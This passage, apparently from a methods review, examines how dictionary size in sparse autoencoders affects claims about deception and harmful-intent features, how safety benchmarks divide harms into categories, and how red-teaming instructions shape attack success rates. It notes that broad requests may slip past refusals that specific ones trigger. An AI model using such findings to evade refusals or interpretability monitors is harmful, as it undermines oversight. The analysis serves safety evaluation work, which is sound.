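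These rates come from a spelling task and do not estimate the share of harmful requests that a latent would miss. The original measure uses hand-set cut-offs and leaves out partial absorption, so Chanin and colleagues think it is an underestimate. Choosing a small dictionary does not avoid the problem. With fewer latents than features, an autoencoder can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, which researchers call *hedging*. A merged latent may then be active on inputs that contain only one of those features.

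### Three safety claims under a change of size

The number of deception-related features found in a model may depend on the size of the dictionary. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries of three sizes, up to 33.5 million latents, on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They described some of the latents as responding to deception, power-seeking or dangerous content. A larger dictionary could raise the count of deception-related latents by splitting one latent into five, by adding latents for kinds of deception that the smaller one missed, or by adding latents that combine deception with topics such as finance and dating.

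The count also depends on the training objective. Braun and colleagues trained three dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, each starting with 46,080 latents. The first learned to reconstruct the activations, as in the equations above. The second learned to preserve the model's final output, and the third learned to preserve both the output and the activations in later layers. The researchers then compared versions that disturbed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

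| Training objective | Latents still in use | Active latents per input | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct activations | 26,000 | 69 | 0.145 |
| Preserve output | 22,000 | 28 | 0.144 |
| Preserve output and later layers | 15,000 | 37 | 0.125 |

The third dictionary disturbed the model least and used the fewest latents. If the same share of each dictionary's latents were related to deception, the first would contain about 70% more of them than the third, although the model is the same. A researcher can report that a dictionary contains 40 latents that met a stated rule for being about deception, but that count describes the dictionary and gives little indication of how many such features the model has or how inclined it is to deceive.

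A second common claim is that researchers searched a model for some feature and did not find it. As the 657 novel latents show, a dictionary can easily lack a latent for something the model represents. Anthropic's researchers expected even their largest dictionary to contain orders of magnitude fewer features than the model. A dictionary can also lack a general latent because several narrower ones cover the same concept, so a search for "deception" may fail while latents for particular kinds of lie go unnoticed. Running more prompts through the same dictionary would tighten the statistical bounds on a failure rate, but it cannot reveal a latent that the dictionary lacks.

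A probe offers a partial check, because if it can pick out deceptive text from the activations, they contain the information even if no latent matches it. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, no dictionary's latents matched the probes. But a probe can only look for a concept that someone has already named, and its success does not prove that the model uses the information. In an experiment on chess models that Shi and colleagues describe, probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a model with random weights, because castling rights can be guessed from the move number and the notation. If a search of several dictionaries and a probe both fail, that is better evidence of absence than either failure alone, but only for the layers and kinds of text that the researchers examined.

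Absorption most directly threatens the third claim, that a given latent detects harmful intent. Suppose a latent is active on requests about weapons, fraud and stalking, and every example a researcher inspects looks right. If the dictionary also has a latent for poisons, that latent may have absorbed the harmful-intent direction, and the general latent would then be inactive on requests to poison someone. The researcher cannot find this fault by reading the texts on which the general latent is most active, because the missed requests are not among them. Finding it requires testing the latent on many kinds of labelled harmful requests to see which it misses. The missed kinds may differ at another dictionary size.

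Latents have also done worse than probes as detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested both with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, classifiers built on latents did worse on average in all four conditions, though they did better on some individual datasets. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and five methods trained on labelled examples beat the latents. For one model, they had to use a dictionary trained on a different version of that model, which makes those results less reliable. Neither study shows how well either method detects harmful intent, but a team that can label examples has good reason to try a probe first.

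All three claims can change even if the size stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that changing only the random starting point of training changes which latents appear. The size of this effect varies with the method. When Leask and colleagues trained two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A deception latent that appears in every run is therefore a better basis for a safety claim than one that appears in only one.

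### Nested dictionaries

The most widely used response to absorption is to train several sizes at once. In a nested or *Matryoshka* dictionary, named after the Russian dolls, the first 16,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 32,000, and then all 65,000. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss for one input as follows, leaving aside a term that keeps latents from falling out of use:

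L = Σₘ cₘ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λS(h)

The sum runs over the chosen sizes m, x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, cₘ is the weight for that size, and S(h) is the sparsity penalty. If the first group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" latent must be active on "short" for the group to reconstruct that word well. Leaving it inactive would reduce the sparsity penalty but increase the first group's reconstruction error.

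The evidence that nesting reduces absorption is fairly strong. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained nested and ordinary dictionaries on the same data, in the same order and with the same settings, so differences in the results can be attributed to the nesting. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, nested dictionaries had the least absorption, and their advantage on tests of separating concepts grew with dictionary size, although they reconstructed the activations slightly less well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same pattern in artificial data whose true features are known, with nested dictionaries matching those features best despite poor reconstruction.

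Nesting also has drawbacks. Peter and Søgaard found that ordinary dictionaries, when cut down to their most important latents, were easier to interpret than nested ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that nesting does not fully fix the faults of sparse autoencoders. Widely shared tools still use nesting. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which uses nested training at sizes of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

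Nesting makes the choice of a single size less important, but the researcher has to choose a list of sizes and the weight of each. The same concept may fall in the first group under one list and the second under another. Shi and colleagues add that nesting imposes a hierarchy from general to specific in advance, so finding such a hierarchy in the trained dictionary doesn't prove that the model has one.

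### Splitting as a product of the objective

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must meet once training has minimised the basic loss. One is that no latent can be active only when another particular latent is active. A "short" latent beside a complete "starts with S" latent would break this condition, because every text that activates the first would also activate the second. The loss therefore pushes the dictionary to split or absorb the general concept, even if the language model represents both the general and the specific concept.

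Dorrell also works out that, as the dictionary grows without limit, the latents become narrower until each *ray* of data (the set of activations that point in the same direction) has its own latent. In this account, splitting doesn't naturally stop at any dictionary size.

The mathematics assumes an ideal encoder, which real sparse autoencoders only approximate. Dorrell found that trained dictionaries met the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed to meet them on data less similar to it. A safety team that trains a dictionary on ordinary web text and applies it to attacks on a model should expect it to fit less well.

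Dorrell's result is a reason not to treat splitting as a finding about the model, but it does not help researchers pick a dictionary size. The question becomes which objective to use, since a different loss would favour different latents.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that natural units exist. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large but finite set. They prove that this set is unique under certain conditions. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many latents on some input.

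One of the conditions is that atoms occur in all combinations and with varying strengths. The colour-and-shape example violates this condition because blue and square always appear there in the same proportion. If a network represented how blue and how square an object is, and the two varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could not reconstruct both, and the dictionary of nine would lose its advantage. So the disagreement over natural units depends partly on how freely the strengths of concepts vary inside real models, which is an empirical question.

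A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the condition admits rarer atoms. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. The theorem holds only if the number of active latents is right.

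Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the latents in the dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. This is consistent with the 657 novel latents that Leask and colleagues found in a larger GPT-2 dictionary, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and also add many new ones.

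The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return if the dictionary keeps growing. Peng and colleagues found examples, including a latent for words that start with "a". In the dictionary of 512 latents, the best such latent was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". At 2,048 latents the figure fell to 24%, and at 131,072 it was back at 95%. But the larger dictionaries also allowed more latents to be active at once. When the researchers allowed the same number in the smaller ones, the dip disappeared. Much of what researchers have blamed on dictionary size may therefore come from allowing too few active latents.

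If the theory holds for the internal layers of chat models, dictionary size will matter much less for common concepts, as long as the dictionary is large and researchers can find the right sparsity. Size will still matter for rare concepts, because it determines how far down the list of atoms a dictionary reaches. Some of the concepts that safety researchers most want to find, such as a plan to evade oversight, may well be rare in the training text. About 30% of the latents in the dictionary of 4,096 did not persist. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested their predictions on the internal layers that safety researchers usually study. Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark did use such layers, and absorption was still getting worse at 65,000 latents. The theory can explain this if those dictionaries were too small or too sparse, but testing that explanation would require training larger,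 less sparse ones.

### Reading single neurons

Another proposal is to do without a learned dictionary. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable, and estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic researchers report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

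A network has a fixed number of neurons, so this approach removes the choice of dictionary size, but it leaves other choices about granularity. Cammarata's estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which makes two units out of one neuron. The model's developers also choose the number of neurons, so a count of deception-related neurons would not be comparable between a small model and a large one. If forty neurons each respond to some aspect of deception, a researcher still has to decide whether to count them as one feature or forty.

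It is also unclear how neurons compare with latents in practice. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries scored higher than neurons both at isolating named concepts and on automated interpretability. But the automated interpretability score is a weak guide. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of sparse autoencoders at random values, or kept their directions close to random ones. These autoencoders still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

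### Choosing a size for a stated task

To detect something already named, such as requests for help with poisons, a team first collects labelled examples of many kinds and trains a probe on them. If the team also wants to use latents, perhaps because they are easier to inspect, it can train dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels and check which kinds of request each one misses. It should test groups of latents as well as single ones, since "starts with L" needed two. The team then picks the combination that works best on one set of examples and reports its performance on another, because on the examples used to pick it, the best of a dozen dictionaries will look better than it is.

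Dictionaries have an advantage over probes when researchers are searching for unknown problems, because a probe can't be used to find a concept that nobody has thought of. A large dictionary is more likely to contain a rare feature, and a small or nested one is more likely to keep general latents intact, so it makes sense to search both. A latent that appears at only one size may still be a useful lead, which researchers can check by changing the latent's strength and watching what the model does.

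If a team wants to change the model, for example by suppressing knowledge of dangerous biology, suppressing a broad latent may remove harmless knowledge too, and suppressing a narrow one may leave some of the target behind. To find a suitable dictionary size, the team has to measure both how much of the target is removed and how much harm is done to the model's other abilities. For an inventory of everything the model represents, there is no good reason to consider any one size correct. A researcher who needs a count can publish it for several sizes, along with the rule for deciding which latents qualify.

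General quality scores are a poor substitute for such tests. In the chess and Othello models that Shi and colleagues review, dictionaries with 8,192 latents captured the board state better than those with 4,096, but the usual scores, which use no labels, did not distinguish between the two sizes. Differences between sizes may also be noise from the random starting point of training. Chanin (2026) audited Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark and found that, when each dictionary has been trained only once, two scores must differ by about four times the standard deviation between training runs for the difference to be reliable.

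Trying several sizes is practical for small models. Running the full benchmark on one dictionary of about 16,000 latents takes a little under two hours on a consumer graphics card, after a setup of two and a half hours. If the difference in task performance between two sizes is within the noise, the choice between them is arbitrary for that purpose, and the team can use the smaller one because it takes less compute to run.

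## Dividing harms into categories for safety tests

Safety tests for chatbots also depend on categories, which people usually choose by hand. Testers list kinds of harm, write prompts for each kind, and report how often a model fails in each category, overall, or both. Their lists range from a handful of categories to thousands.

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the categories of several existing prompt sets, including HarmBench and BeaverTails, and introduces a much finer list for its own method, HARM. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives 314 categories from laws and company policies. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, has published two versions of its benchmark: a trial version, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal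 and colleagues, 2024), and its successor, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025).

| Prompt set | Categories, from broad to specific | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7, 22 | 510 |
| BeaverTails | 14 | 16,851 |
| MLCommons version 0.5 | 13 hazards, 7 of them tested | 43,090 |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 3, 12 | 12,000 in the official test |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 4, 16, 45, 314 | 5,694 |
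| HARM | 8, 71, 274, 2,255 | 128,766 |

The 2024 sets are now more useful as designs than as records of model safety, because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Some remain in use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, features AILuminate and HELM Safety, a suite of five tests that includes HarmBench. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the AILuminate family has 59,624 text prompts and has been used to test 109 models. MLCommons says its newer jailbreak tests keep the same 12 hazards. Many other benchmarks are no longer maintained. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 benchmarks and found stale code repositories for 137.

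Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and Stanford HAI suggests that current tests may not be fine-grained enough to separate them. Spreading out the overall scores would take harder prompts rather than finer categories, but finer categories could still show that two models with the same score fail on different kinds of harm.

### Where the categories come from

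Zeng and colleagues collected the risks named in eight government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. HarmBench draws on four companies' usage policies and on research about misuse. MLCommons chose its hazard categories by consensus in an open working group. Zhang and colleagues started from an existing list of terms for testing social bias and used GPT-4 to produce similar lists for seven other kinds of harm. For other datasets, including BeaverTails, annotators sort existing prompts into categories.

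Zeng and colleagues checked three earlier benchmarks against the 45 categories in the third level of their own taxonomy. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older prompt sets, covered 32. None of the three benchmarks covered automated decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, although regulators in all three jurisdictions single these out. AIR-Bench covers all 45 categories because it was built from that taxonomy.

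Coverage also depends on the level of category used to measure it. A benchmark with prompts only about race would cover "hate speech" at the third level, but it would miss AIR-Bench's separate fourth-level categories for hate speech about age, occupation and genetic information. Zeng and colleagues chose the third level for the comparison as a balance between specific and general categories.

Categories based on policies can change when the policies do. In January 2024, OpenAI removed military uses from the risks listed in its usage policy. A test based on the old policy counts helping with military requests as a failure, while one based on the new policy leaves those requests out. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of these requests.

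Few benchmarks make these limits clear. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 specify which risks they cover.

### Prompts per category

When the number of prompts is fixed, adding categories leaves fewer prompts for each. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts for each of its 314 categories. If a model refuses all 18 in a category, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 15%, according to the zero-failure bound from earlier.

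Even this figure holds only if the 18 prompts are independent, which is unlikely. Zeng and colleagues wrote 1,873 original prompts, or about six per category, and produced the rest by rewording these in uncommon dialects or adding an appeal to authority. If a model always responds to a reworded prompt as it does to the original, each category has only about six independent trials, and the bound rises to 39%. The true bound probably lies between the two.

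| Level | Categories | Average prompts in each | Bound if all prompts are independent | Bound if only the originals count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,424 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 356 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 45 | 127 | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 314 | 18 | 15% | 39% |

To reach a bound of 1% in every fourth-level category, the testers would need 299 independent prompts in each, or 93,886 in all. That is more than 16 times the size of the benchmark.

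AILuminate, by contrast, uses broad hazard categories with 1,000 prompts each. If a system fails on none of the prompts for a hazard, the upper bound on its failure rate for that hazard is 0.3%. But "nonviolent crimes" includes fraud, theft, drug crimes, hacking and the illegal manufacture of firearms, and the failure rate for firearms alone could be much higher than 0.3%.

Having several levels of categories eases this trade-off, because testers can combine results from fine categories into results for coarse ones. Zeng and colleagues use the third level to compare models and the fourth to look for specific weaknesses.

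Testers can also divide prompts by who is asking or how they ask. AILuminate has two types of user, one who asks for harmful help directly and one who tries simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Crossing these with the 12 hazards gives 24 groups of about 500 prompts each. AILuminate 1.0 doesn't grade the two types separately, though Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a future version could. Dividing prompts by hazard alone can hide differences between types of user. In version 0.5, many systems gave more unsafe responses to prompts written as if by malicious or vulnerable users than to those written as if by typical users.

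### Equal and unequal weights

AILuminate gives every hazard the same number of prompts, so its pooled rate equals the average of its category rates. Version 0.5 divided its 43,090 prompts very unevenly. Hate accounted for 27,250 of them (63%), mainly because the testers used templates that inserted the names of many groups. Only 1,810 concerned suicide and self-harm.

The imbalance could have distorted a pooled rate badly, but in one case it made little difference. Vidgen and colleagues graded other systems against reference models whose failure rates ranged from 0.3% for weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes. Weighting the seven rates by the number of prompts gives an average of about 1.2%, and weighting them equally gives 1.1%. The two averages are close because the rate for hate, 1.3%, happens to be near them. If the prompt counts for hate (27,250) and sex-related crimes (2,050) had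 been swapped, the weighted average would have been 2.2%.

When categories count equally, each hazard's weight also depends on how the categories are drawn. AILuminate groups its 12 hazards into five physical ones, five nonphysical ones, and two "contextual" ones (sexual content and specialised advice) that are harmful only in some settings. If the three groups counted equally instead of the 12 hazards, the contextual hazards would have a third of the weight rather than a sixth. This would raise the average of AILuminate's current reference scores only slightly, from 18.7% to 19.2%.

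Neither scheme uses *natural weights*, which match how often real users ask about each harm. One way to get them is to sample prompts from actual conversations, but Ghosh and colleagues consider it almost impossible to use recorded prompts because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests. Natural weights would also leave rare dangers almost untested. If one harmful request in 10,000 concerned nerve gas, a natural sample of 12,000 harmful requests would include about one such prompt.

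A tester who knows roughly how common each kind of request is can avoid this problem by giving every category enough prompts to measure its failure rate, then weighting each rate by how common those requests are. Yu and colleagues calculated that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in the risk implied for real use once the calculation included how common the requests were.

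### Prompts that fit two categories

AILuminate assigns every prompt to a single hazard, but a response may fall under a different hazard or more than one. A prompt meant to elicit defamation might lead a model to explain how to commit a crime instead. A response that endorses violence against an ethnic group is hateful and also encourages violent crime.

AILuminate's annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any of the hazards. The benchmark then counts each failure once, under the hazard of the prompt. This avoids double counting in the overall rate, but it changes what the hazard scores mean. A defamation score of 10% means that a tenth of the defamation prompts led to an unacceptable response, not necessarily a defamatory one. Ghosh and colleagues propose that future versions classify the response itself. Those versions would need a rule for responses that fit two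 hazards.

### What a finer list adds to coverage

Zhang and colleagues studied how a fine-grained taxonomy affects the choice of prompts. Their top-down method takes a list of specific behaviours, gives a language model a few at a time, and asks it to write test questions about them. As the set of questions grows, the program adjusts its sampling to spread them evenly over the list.

The researchers compared the results of their top-down method with BeaverTails, using self-harm as the example. They relabelled the 148 BeaverTails self-harm prompts with their own finer terms, using keywords and manual review. Most of the prompts fell under a few behaviours, such as suicide. Emotional harm, one of the three main divisions of self-harm in the new taxonomy, was almost absent. The top-down method produced about 10,000 self-harm questions spread over roughly 90 terms, including hair-pulling, extreme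 fasting and refusal of medical treatment.

This is good evidence that a broad category can look well covered while most of its prompts concern a few behaviours. It does not isolate the effect of the taxonomy, because the second set is almost 70 times as large and a bigger set would probably include more rare behaviours anyway. Zhang and colleagues also measured evenness with the list they used to generate their questions, which favours their set.

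Equal numbers of questions about hair-pulling and suicide do not reflect real-world risk, which depends on how often people ask about each and how much harm a bad answer could do. The comparison also counted prompts rather than failures, so it does not show whether models do worse on the rarer behaviours.

Some of the terms overlap. The list has both "self-poisoning" and "self-induced poisoning", and both "burning oneself" and "self-inflicted burns". A method that gives every term the same number of questions gives these behaviours double weight. The taxonomy also defines self-harm unusually broadly, including gambling addiction and extreme sports without safety measures. AILuminate explicitly allows a model to encourage extreme sports, because self-harm is not the aim. Self-harm scores from the two tests would therefore measure different things.

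### How AILuminate turns results into grades

AILuminate grades a system on each hazard and overall, according to the share of its responses that violate the standard. A system earns "Excellent" if that share is 0.1% or less. The other grades depend on how the share compares with that of a reference system, which combines the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each hazard and overall, the reference rate is the higher of the two models' violation rates.

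| Grade | Violation rate compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Half or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

The same violation rate can receive different grades for different hazards. MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, a report on one system, defines "Good" as a violation rate of 5.6% to 16.7% for hate and 12.2% to 36.6% for indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas and nuclear bombs. A system with a 20% violation rate on both would be graded Fair on hate and Good on indiscriminate weapons.

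If the prompts and judgements stay the same, merging hazards can change the grades for individual hazards but not the overall grade, which is based on the failure rate across all prompts. Suppose a system fails on 20% of hate prompts, which is graded Fair, and 10% of weapons prompts, which is graded Very Good. If MLCommons merged the two hazards, the system would fail on 15% of the combined prompts and be graded Good, and the report would no longer show its weakness on hate.

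Merging can also lower a grade, because the reference rate is the higher of two reference models' failure rates. Suppose one reference model fails on 10% of prompts for one hazard and 20% for another, and the second model does the reverse. The reference rate is then 20% for both hazards, so a system that fails on 24% of each is graded Good on both. If the hazards are merged, each reference model fails on 15% of the combined prompts. The system's 24% is now 1.6 times the reference rate, so its grade drops to Fair.

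Version 0.5 instead used a system's worst hazard grade as its overall grade. MLCommons' *AI Safety v0.5 Benchmark Report* rates one anonymous system a moderate risk on child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes but a high risk on weapons, hate and violent crimes, so the system is high risk overall. Of the 13 systems that Vidgen and colleagues tested, five were high risk overall, but only three were high risk on every hazard.

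Under that rule, merging hazards could change the overall grade. Suppose a system's only high-risk grade is for weapons, where it fails on 1.3% of prompts, more than four times the reference rate of 0.3%. On violent crimes it fails on 0.4%, slightly below the reference rate of 0.5%. If the testers merged the two hazards, the combined failure rate would be about 0.7%, which is close enough to the reference rate for a moderate grade. The system would then have no high-risk grades, so its overall grade would improve.

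The pooled rule is more stable, but it can hide a severe weakness. A system that failed on every weapons prompt and on 5% of the prompts for each other hazard would fail on 12.9% of all prompts. The reference system's published hazard scores imply that its overall failure rate is between about 9% and 19%, so the hypothetical system would still be graded Good overall. Its weapons grade would be Poor, which is a strong reason to read the hazard grades as well.

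The grades are also coarse categories. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, eight of the 15 listed systems are graded Good overall, which covers a threefold range of violation rates. Ghosh and colleagues add that errors by the models that judge responses can leave a system's true grade uncertain. If merging categories changes a system's grade by one step, that change may therefore be smaller than the measurement error.

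### Models that are safe overall and weak in one category

In AIR-Bench, Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest average refusal rate of 22 models, at 89%. Yet the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. When 45 categories are weighted equally, a refusal rate of 20% instead of 90% in one category lowers the average by only 1.6 percentage points, so a reader who sees only the average would be unlikely to notice the low rate.

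A low refusal rate for medical or legal advice isn't necessarily a serious fault, since people often have good reasons to ask for it. AILuminate accepts advice that comes with a suitable disclaimer, while AIR-Bench's general scoring rule gives no credit for one.

The choice of which categories to include also affects the refusal rate. On the 11 categories that match risks the EU AI Act treats as high or unacceptable, the Claude 3 models refused about 71% of requests on average. A company could cite the higher figure and a regulator the lower one from the same test.

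Zeng and colleagues report gaps in narrower categories at the fourth level. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but often agreed to write political advertisements. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on automated decisions in general but less well on decisions about eligibility for education. Models also tended to refuse requests about suicide more often than requests about cutting.

With so few prompts in each category, some of these gaps will be due to chance. A model with a 5% chance of failing each prompt, independently of the others, would fail at least three of 18 in about 18 of the 314 categories. The result for cutting is more convincing because it appears across models. But every model received the same prompts, so a few unusually mild requests about cutting could have produced the whole pattern.

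Zhang and colleagues score six open models from 0 to 100 in eight broad categories, with higher scores meaning safer. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 87 overall, with 97 for unethical behaviour and 76 for environmental and social ethics. Vicuna and Beaver had almost the same overall scores, 77.7 and 77.5. Vicuna also leads, by 77.6 to 77.3, when the eight categories are weighted equally. But if privacy, Vicuna's weakest category, were split into two categories with the same scores as the original, Beaver would lead by 77.0 to 76.5. Alpaca, a model without safety training, scored lowest in all eight categories, so it would rank last under any weighting of them.

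### The case for fine categories and the case for coarse ones

Supporters of fine taxonomies argue that failures are often concentrated in a few categories, and that a developer can fix a problem only after finding it. The results on regulated advice support this. A developer who knew only that Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of requests would not know which categories needed work. Fine categories also help testers notice harms they have written no prompts for, as the self-harm comparison shows.

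Coarse categories give steadier figures, which makes it easier to compare models and follow them over time. Suppose two models each refuse about 90% of requests. With 18 independent prompts, a gap between them must be about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With the 127 prompts of an average third-level category, 7 points are enough, and over the whole of AIR-Bench, about 1 point is. A buyer choosing between two models can therefore learn little from most of the 314 separate results.

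Coarse scores are comparable only if they are calculated in the same way. Solanke found that some safety benchmarks weight the parts of their overall score equally, while others weight them by domain or by difficulty, and that "safety score" can refer to quite different standards. Coarse scores from the same benchmark are usually comparable, but scores from different benchmarks often are not, even when their categories have the same names.

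Testers can get much of the benefit of both fine and broad categories by working in two stages. They use the fine categories to find possible weak points, then write new prompts for those categories alone. If 18 of AIR-Bench's 314 categories looked weak, writing 300 new prompts for each would take 5,400 prompts, compared with about 94,000 to test every category that thoroughly. The new prompts should be different requests, not rewordings of the old ones. This approach can still miss a weak category if the model happened to pass all of its 18 original prompts. When a single failure could do severe harm, as with biological weapons, it makes sense to test the category thoroughly whatever the first stage finds.

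## How the list of categories steers testers and experts

A list of categories can affect a safety result before anyone collects data. Testers write prompts about the harms listed in their instructions, and experts who estimate risks divide probability among the options on the form. Two teams that start from different lists may therefore gather different data, and splitting or merging categories afterwards cannot undo the difference.

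### Broad and specific instructions for red teaming

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories. Some never stated what would count as harmful. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm can therefore give testers very different tasks.

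The researchers then ran an experiment that varied the instructions and kept the attack procedure the same. They took five real instruction texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each one to name a harm from a published taxonomy. For physical harm, the broad version named only the domain, the medium version named loss of life, and the specific version added a particular means of causing it. Rewriting the five texts for three domains at three levels of specificity produced 45 instruction texts.

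For each text, an attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against five target models. Another model scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 were valid. In the rest, the target failed to return a usable response.

| Harm domain | Broad | Medium | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (people's control over their own decisions) | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
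| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All attempts | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The pooled success rate falls and then partly recovers as the instructions become more specific, but only psychological harm follows this pattern. For autonomy and physical harm, the rate falls at each step, and an equal-weighted average of those two domains goes from 16.9% to 16.0% to 13.9%. Someone who saw only the pooled rates might advise testers to avoid medium specificity. Someone who saw the rates for each domain might instead recommend broad instructions for autonomy and physical harm and specific ones for psychological harm.

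Most of the decline in the success rate for physical harm comes from one target model, GLM-5.2, which Feffer and colleagues describe as heavily guarded. On that model, the rate fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.1% with medium ones, then stayed about level at 5.3%. If each target had about the same number of valid attempts, the other four averaged roughly 14.8%, 15.1% and 14.3% across the same three levels.

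Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in a well-guarded model, while a broad request can avoid them. For autonomy, they think narrow instructions leave the attacker fewer ideas to try. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

### How much the instructions matter

The harm domain named in the instructions affected an attempt's odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. The researchers estimated these odds, meaning the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it fails, with a statistical model. A typical difference (one standard deviation) between target models multiplied the odds by about 1.31, and a typical difference between harm domains multiplied them by about 1.24.

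Specificity had a smaller effect overall. In the pooled rates, the odds of success were about 1.17 times as high with broad instructions as with medium ones. But within psychological harm, the odds were about 1.54 times as high with specific instructions as with medium ones. These ratios come from raw rates and the earlier two come from the fitted model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pooling hides much of the effect.

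The length of the instructions predicted success better than their specificity did. Short and long instructions had success rates of 18.0% and 19.2%, compared with 14.9% for medium-length ones. Instructions with examples of harm had higher success rates than those without, while instructions with definitions of harm had lower rates. These results are less certain than those for specificity because the researchers did not vary these features independently, and instructions with examples also differed from the others in many other ways. All the factors in the model together explained only about 10% of the variation in success.

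The main weakness of the specificity result is that each domain had only one specific harm. With a different psychological harm, the recovery from 16.0% to 22.7% might not have appeared. The 20,812 attempts do not solve this, since they all came from 45 texts and three specific harms. The statistical model also has no term for similarities among attempts that share an instruction text, so it may overstate how certain the differences are.

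The main experiment used one attacker and one judge. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated it with a stronger model as the attacker, and then with that model as a target. This makes the patterns less likely to be specific to one attacker, but another judge could still have produced different rates.

Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise cannot certify that harms are absent if testers were never instructed to look for them. The argument is sound, but their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm testers found. The self-harm prompts described earlier are better evidence, because a broad category left emotional harm almost untested.

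### Unpacking a possibility into parts

Although the five instruction texts came from exercises with human testers, the testers in the experiment were all language models. Psychologists have studied how lists affect people, but mostly in a different task, judging probabilities.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) the support for its alternative, then:

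judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a description means replacing it with a list of its parts, as when "an accident" becomes "a traffic accident, drowning or any other accident". Together, the parts usually have more support than the original description, so unpacking A raises the judged probability of A, and unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A.

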